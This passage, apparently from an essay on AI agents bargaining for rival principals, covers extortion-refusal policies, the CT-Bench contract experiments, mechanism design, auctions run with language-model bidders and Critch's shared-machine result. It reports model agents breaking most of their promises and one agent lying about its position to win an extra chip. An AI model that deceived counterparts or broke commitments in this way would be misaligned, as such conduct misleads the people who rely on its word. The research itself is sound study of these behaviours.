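Bob could instead instruct his agent never to give in. If Alice believes this, threatening him can only cost her $100, so she should leave him alone. Bob then loses nothing, whereas he lost $150 on average with the surrogate goal. He also doesn't have to find a harmless threat that costs Alice the same as a harmful one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a public announcement can make refusal more believable, since someone who has promised never to give in loses credibility if they do.

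Alice may threaten Bob anyway, either because she doesn't believe him or because she committed herself before she heard of his policy. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that carrying out a threat usually hurts the blackmailer too, and that blackmailers make their threats plausible by binding themselves irrevocably or by seeming irrational. If both sides have bound themselves, Alice runs the ads and Bob loses $500, as with two tough delegates who reach no deal. With the figures used here, refusal costs Bob less than the surrogate goal as long as fewer than three rivals in ten go ahead regardless. The more damage a threat could do, the rarer such rivals have to be for refusal to remain the better choice.

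A rival with many targets may even welcome a refusal. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who hopes one will resist, because punishing that one will make the other nineteen comply. If Alice spends $100 on ruining Bob's reputation and nineteen other shopkeepers then pay her $300 each, she collects $5,700. Bob's policy might still protect him if Alice can easily make an example of someone else.

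Refusal also requires the agent to recognise a threat. A supplier who says it will stop deliveries until the retailer pays its overdue bills is protecting itself, and would stop them even if this could not change the retailer's mind. An agent that mistakes this for a threat and refuses to pay could lose a good supplier. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. With the three-step method, failing to recognise a threat does less harm, because the agent then responds as it would have without the surrogate goal.

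Baumann suggests combining the two policies by adopting a surrogate goal first and only then considering tougher measures such as refusal, so that any punishment for the toughness falls on the surrogate. This could work if the agent decides whether to be tough, because it cares about the burned money. If Bob decides, a rival who wants to change his mind has to hurt something Bob cares about, and will run the ads.

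## Contracts, bargaining rules and one agent for both sides

Bob would not need a surrogate goal if a court would enforce Alice's promise to leave his business alone. With this kind of outside help, principals do not have to change their agents' objectives. They can let the agents sign binding contracts, have them trade under rules that reward honesty, or share a single agent.

### Paying for each other's steps

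Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game called CT-Bench to test whether selfish language models do better when they can make binding commitments. Two agents, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. The start and goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so an agent that takes it and gives up one of its chips for each step keeps ten chips and scores 70.

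The system prompt told each agent that it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score" and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. In the main version of the game, agents could only promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, not swap chips, so an agent that had already got what it needed had no selfish reason to keep its word. On average, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1%, and Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, failed to keep 94%.

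On 20 of the 80 boards, each agent could finish without help. On another 20, neither could. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue could not.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Wyse and colleagues then gave the agents up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before the first move. A tile contract lists squares and which agent owes a chip for each. In the coded version, a separate language model, the judge, turns the agreement into a structured list, which both agents have to approve. Software then transfers a chip whenever an agent steps on a listed square. If the agent that owes the chip has none left, its score drops to zero. In the worded version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation before each move, instead of making a list, and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

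In a points contract, which doesn't mention squares, each agent can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and software transfers them at the end. All these contracts bind the agents to each other, whereas the sales contracts in the duopoly were between an owner and a manager.

The table gives averages across six models. The last row covers only the boards where Red could finish alone.

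| | No contract | Worded tile contract | Points contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 75% | 78% | 89% |
| Both agents finished | 60% | 57% | 62% | 79% |
| Both beat what they could get alone | 0% | 9% | 10% | 6% |

The coded tile contract helped most with models that had done badly without it. With GPT-4.1, both agents finished in 43% of games without a contract and 76% with one. With Llama Maverick, both finished in 95% of games either way. When Wyse and colleagues had agents swap chips on the spot, the coded contract raised the share of games in which both finished only from 65% to 71%, as one would expect if contracts matter mainly when one side has to deliver before the other.

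Worded contracts hurt the agents on boards where neither could finish alone. Both agents finished in 61% of those games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a worded one. The judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the drop. Each agent needed help with two squares, but both kinds of tile contract covered only about 1.3 per agent, so the agents still had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with worded contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract they already had.

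The contract's format may not be the whole explanation, though. Agents with a coded contract saw and confirmed an exact list, which agents with a worded contract never did. A plain-English summary that both sides had to approve might have worked just as well.

Contracts helped most clearly when GPT-4.1 played against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. With Qwen moving first and no contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Enforcing the agreement through a coded tile contract protected GPT-4.1 from broken promises and raised both averages, to 48.5 for GPT-4.1 and 65.2 for Qwen.

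### The stronger side gains little

On the boards where only Red could finish alone, Blue's average score was 68% higher with a coded tile contract than with none. Red's score did not change significantly.

A good contract could have helped both. Suppose both agents can take six-step routes, but Blue lacks one red chip. Without a deal, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red gives Blue the chip for nothing, Red scores 65 and Blue 75. If Blue also promises Red 18 points for finishing, Red ends with 83 and Blue with 57, so both do better than without a deal. In one game, two GPT-4.1 agents agreed on this payment after Red first asked for 20 points.

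Such deals were rare. In 49% of the coded tile contracts on these boards, both agents covered the same number of squares, although only one of them needed help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red would have had to plan a contract and a new route at the same time, and that the models defaulted to balanced terms. Red also needs to know how dependent Blue is. With GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when each agent could see the other's position, and 5.1 when neither could. A principal with a strong fallback might therefore see little reason to join such a system, even though it raises the combined score.

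### What a contract leaves open

A contract needs someone to enforce it. In CT-Bench, software holds every chip and every score, so no agent can hide its assets or leave before handing over what it owes. Two companies would need a court, or a third party that holds their money until both have delivered.

A rival can still mislead the other side before signing. In one negotiation on a board where neither agent could finish alone, Blue's agent claimed it could, and Red's agent believed it. The contract they signed gave Blue an extra green chip, worth 5 points, and the software would have enforced that term like any other. A rival can also refuse to sign anything fair. When Red used take-it-or-leave-it offers on the boards that favoured it, its points contracts gave it a net 7.4 points on average. Enforcement also works equally well for agreements that harm outsiders, such as the vending machines'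 minimum price.

The evidence is also limited. Apart from the GPT-4.1 pairings, the models played only against copies of themselves, and most played each board once per contract type. The models were small or fairly old, and stronger ones may be better at both drafting contracts and finding gaps in them.

### Rules that make honesty pay

A contract does not give agents a reason to be honest about what they want. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies how to design rules that do. A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its true values.

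Economists call a rule strategy-proof if an agent can never do better than to report its principal's values honestly, whatever the other agents do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which agents submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents bid for an item that is worth 90, 65 and 40 to their principals. If all three bid honestly, the first wins, pays 65 and gains 25. If the first agent bid 80 instead, the result would be the same, and if it bid 60, it would lose the item. Its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so an honest bid is best.

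A single buyer and a single seller are harder to satisfy. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side's value is private and the ranges of possible values overlap, no rule can meet all of four conditions:

- The two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
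- No outsider has to put in money.

To see why, suppose a used machine is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. The two should trade unless the machine is worth 80 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. The gains from trade in the four cases are 100, 20, 20 and 0, which average 35.

A buyer who values the machine at 100 can pretend to value it at 20. It then gets the machine half the time, when the seller values it at 0, and pays at most 20 on average when it does, because otherwise a buyer who valued it at 20 would not take part. The lie is worth at least 80 × 0.5 = 40, so the rule has to give an honest buyer at least as much. In the same way, a seller who values the machine at 0 can claim 80, so an honest one must also get at least 40. Buyers who value it at 100 and sellers who value it at 0 each turn up half the time,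 so the rule must give the two sides at least 20 + 20 = 40 on average, but the trades produce only 35.

With only two possible values on each side, some other numbers would avoid the shortfall, but when the values can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, there is always one. Free-form haggling can't avoid it either, because whatever strategies the two sides would use, a rule could have them report their values honestly and then apply those strategies for them, with the same result.

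In practice, the parties have to give up one of the four conditions. They could fix a price of 90 in advance and let either side refuse. Both then have reason to answer honestly, and they trade whenever the buyer values the machine at 100. Their combined gain averages 30 instead of 35. A price of 10 produces the same total. But the seller gets 25 of the 30 at a price of 90, and the buyer gets 25 at a price of 10, so the principals would still have to bargain over the price.

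The theorem means that even two flawless agents, each loyal to its own principal, would miss some good trades, so an impasse between rival agents is not always a sign of greed or bad reasoning. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as context for a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between leading models with private price limits. Even the strongest models left some gains unrealised, and some models accepted deals that lost them money, which the theorem's rational traders would never do. The missed gains may therefore be due as much to poor play as to private information.

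### Do the guarantees survive when language models bid?

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models from Meta. The bidder with the highest value won all 60. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid always equaled the bidder's true value of 90. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid equaled the true value in only one auction, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

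Those errors were probably harmless only because the values were far apart. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival's bid of 85 and miss a profit of 5, while a bid of 100 would beat a rival's bid of 95 and win the item at a loss of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference between the models.

Presenting the same rule more simply can reduce such errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports that four older models underbid in sealed second-price auctions, by averages of 0.5 to 5.3 on items worth up to 49. The average error fell to between 0.1 and 1.2 in an auction where the price rises step by step and each agent decides only whether to stay in. At each step, an agent can see that staying in is safe while the price is below its value, without having to imagine what the others might bid. Zhu and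 colleagues deliberately chose models that make mistakes, and more capable ones already bid close to their true values.

More capable agents help only if the rule is sound. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies rules that assign people to places based on their stated preferences. Strategy-proof rules worked even better with language models than with people, but the models also exploited weaknesses in other rules. They were less truthful even under a rule where people often feel safe answering honestly.

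Albayaydh and Zhao also tried bargaining, where their rules do not guarantee honesty. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent had a different favourite, which it valued twice as much as the other good. Giving each agent all of its favourite good is worth 400 points in total, and splitting both goods evenly is worth 300. When the agents negotiated in free conversation, their deals were worth about 75% of the maximum, no better than even splits. Requiring a set format for offers raised this to 84% with Scout but hardly changed it with the smaller model.

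The researchers then added software that checked each message against the rules before delivering it. This made the results less variable but had little effect on the average. Such a checker can block an offer made out of turn or a bid revealed too early, but it cannot verify whether a correctly formatted claim is true.

### Three ways to defeat an honest auction

An auction needs an operator that the bidders trust. In the example with values of 90, 65 and 40, a dishonest operator who has read the bids could add a fake bid of 89 and charge the winner 89 instead of 65.

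Bidders can also cheat the seller. If the bidder with a value of 65 agrees to stay out, the price falls from 65 to 40, and that bidder and the winner can share the 25 points saved.

The third weakness is that the rule makes honesty the best strategy only for an agent that maximises its own score. Suppose the agent with a value of 65 has a relative objective and expects the winner to bid 90. It can bid 89, lose as before and pay nothing, while cutting the winner's gain from 25 to 1. The rule does not prevent this, although the agent risks having to buy the item if it has misjudged the winner's bid.

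### One agent with two principals

Rival parties can also hand their decisions to a mediator they both accept. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, includes mediators whose plans every agent knows in advance. Each agent proposes a mediator, and the agents choose one by approval vote.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two principals, such as companies or countries, who build one machine to act for both. They agree on its policy (what it will do after anything it might observe) before they switch it on. The shared machine has no opposing agent to threaten or deceive. If the principals cannot agree on a policy, they fall back on separate machines, which for countries could mean an arms race.

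The obvious policy is to maximise a weighted sum of the principals' scores, with fixed weights that they settle by bargaining. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using a weighted sum to combine people's interests. Critch proved that this policy can leave both principals worse off by their own estimates if they disagree about how the world works.

In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 points to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

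If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed, equal weights would never do this. When it sees red, it values giving Alice the whole cake at 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting the cake at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so it splits. Critch shows that with any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

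To settle the bet, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the colour. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had given to the observation. After red, Alice's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 once they are rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting is still worth 20. In general, the machine chooses the action with the highest value of

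w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B]

where w is a principal's starting weight, P is the probability that the principal gave to everything the machine has observed, given what it has done, and E[U] is the score that the principal would now expect from the action. The machine judges Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's.

Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy has this form. If the principals had different beliefs and the weights did not shift, the policy would leave out some bet that both wanted to make, so both could expect to gain from a different policy. If they share beliefs, their weights change by the same factor and the balance stays fixed. Harsanyi's formula is therefore a special case, as *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, notes.

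### Alice and Bob cannot both be right

This policy is Pareto optimal only by the principals' own beliefs. Whatever colour the robot sees, one principal gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30 instead of the 40 from splitting. If the cake is actually equally likely to look red or green, each averages 15 instead of 20. Two overconfident principals can therefore agree on a policy that leaves both worse off on average, and they might do better to discuss why they disagree before they build the robot. Critch assumes they already know each other's beliefs and have had the chance to revise their own.

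These shifts in weight also accumulate. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice had given each of ten independent observations a probability of 60%, while Bob had given each 40%. After all ten, Alice's weight is about 98%, and the machine almost stops serving Bob. He agreed to this when he expected to be the better forecaster, but he now has a strong reason to switch the machine off or build his own. The principals therefore have to agree before deployment and give up the power to withdraw afterwards.

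The theorem does not determine the starting weights either. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal too, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights, and if they cannot agree, there is no shared machine. Critch notes that Alice could seek a larger weight by exaggerating what she would get without a deal, like the retailer who invents a better offer from another supplier. He also warns that principals may misreport their beliefs, and leaves open how to give them an incentive to be honest.

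Even after an honest agreement, a rival could tamper with what the robot observes. For example, if Bob puts a green filter over the robot's camera, he gets the whole cake every time, and the robot gives more weight to his interests in every later decision.
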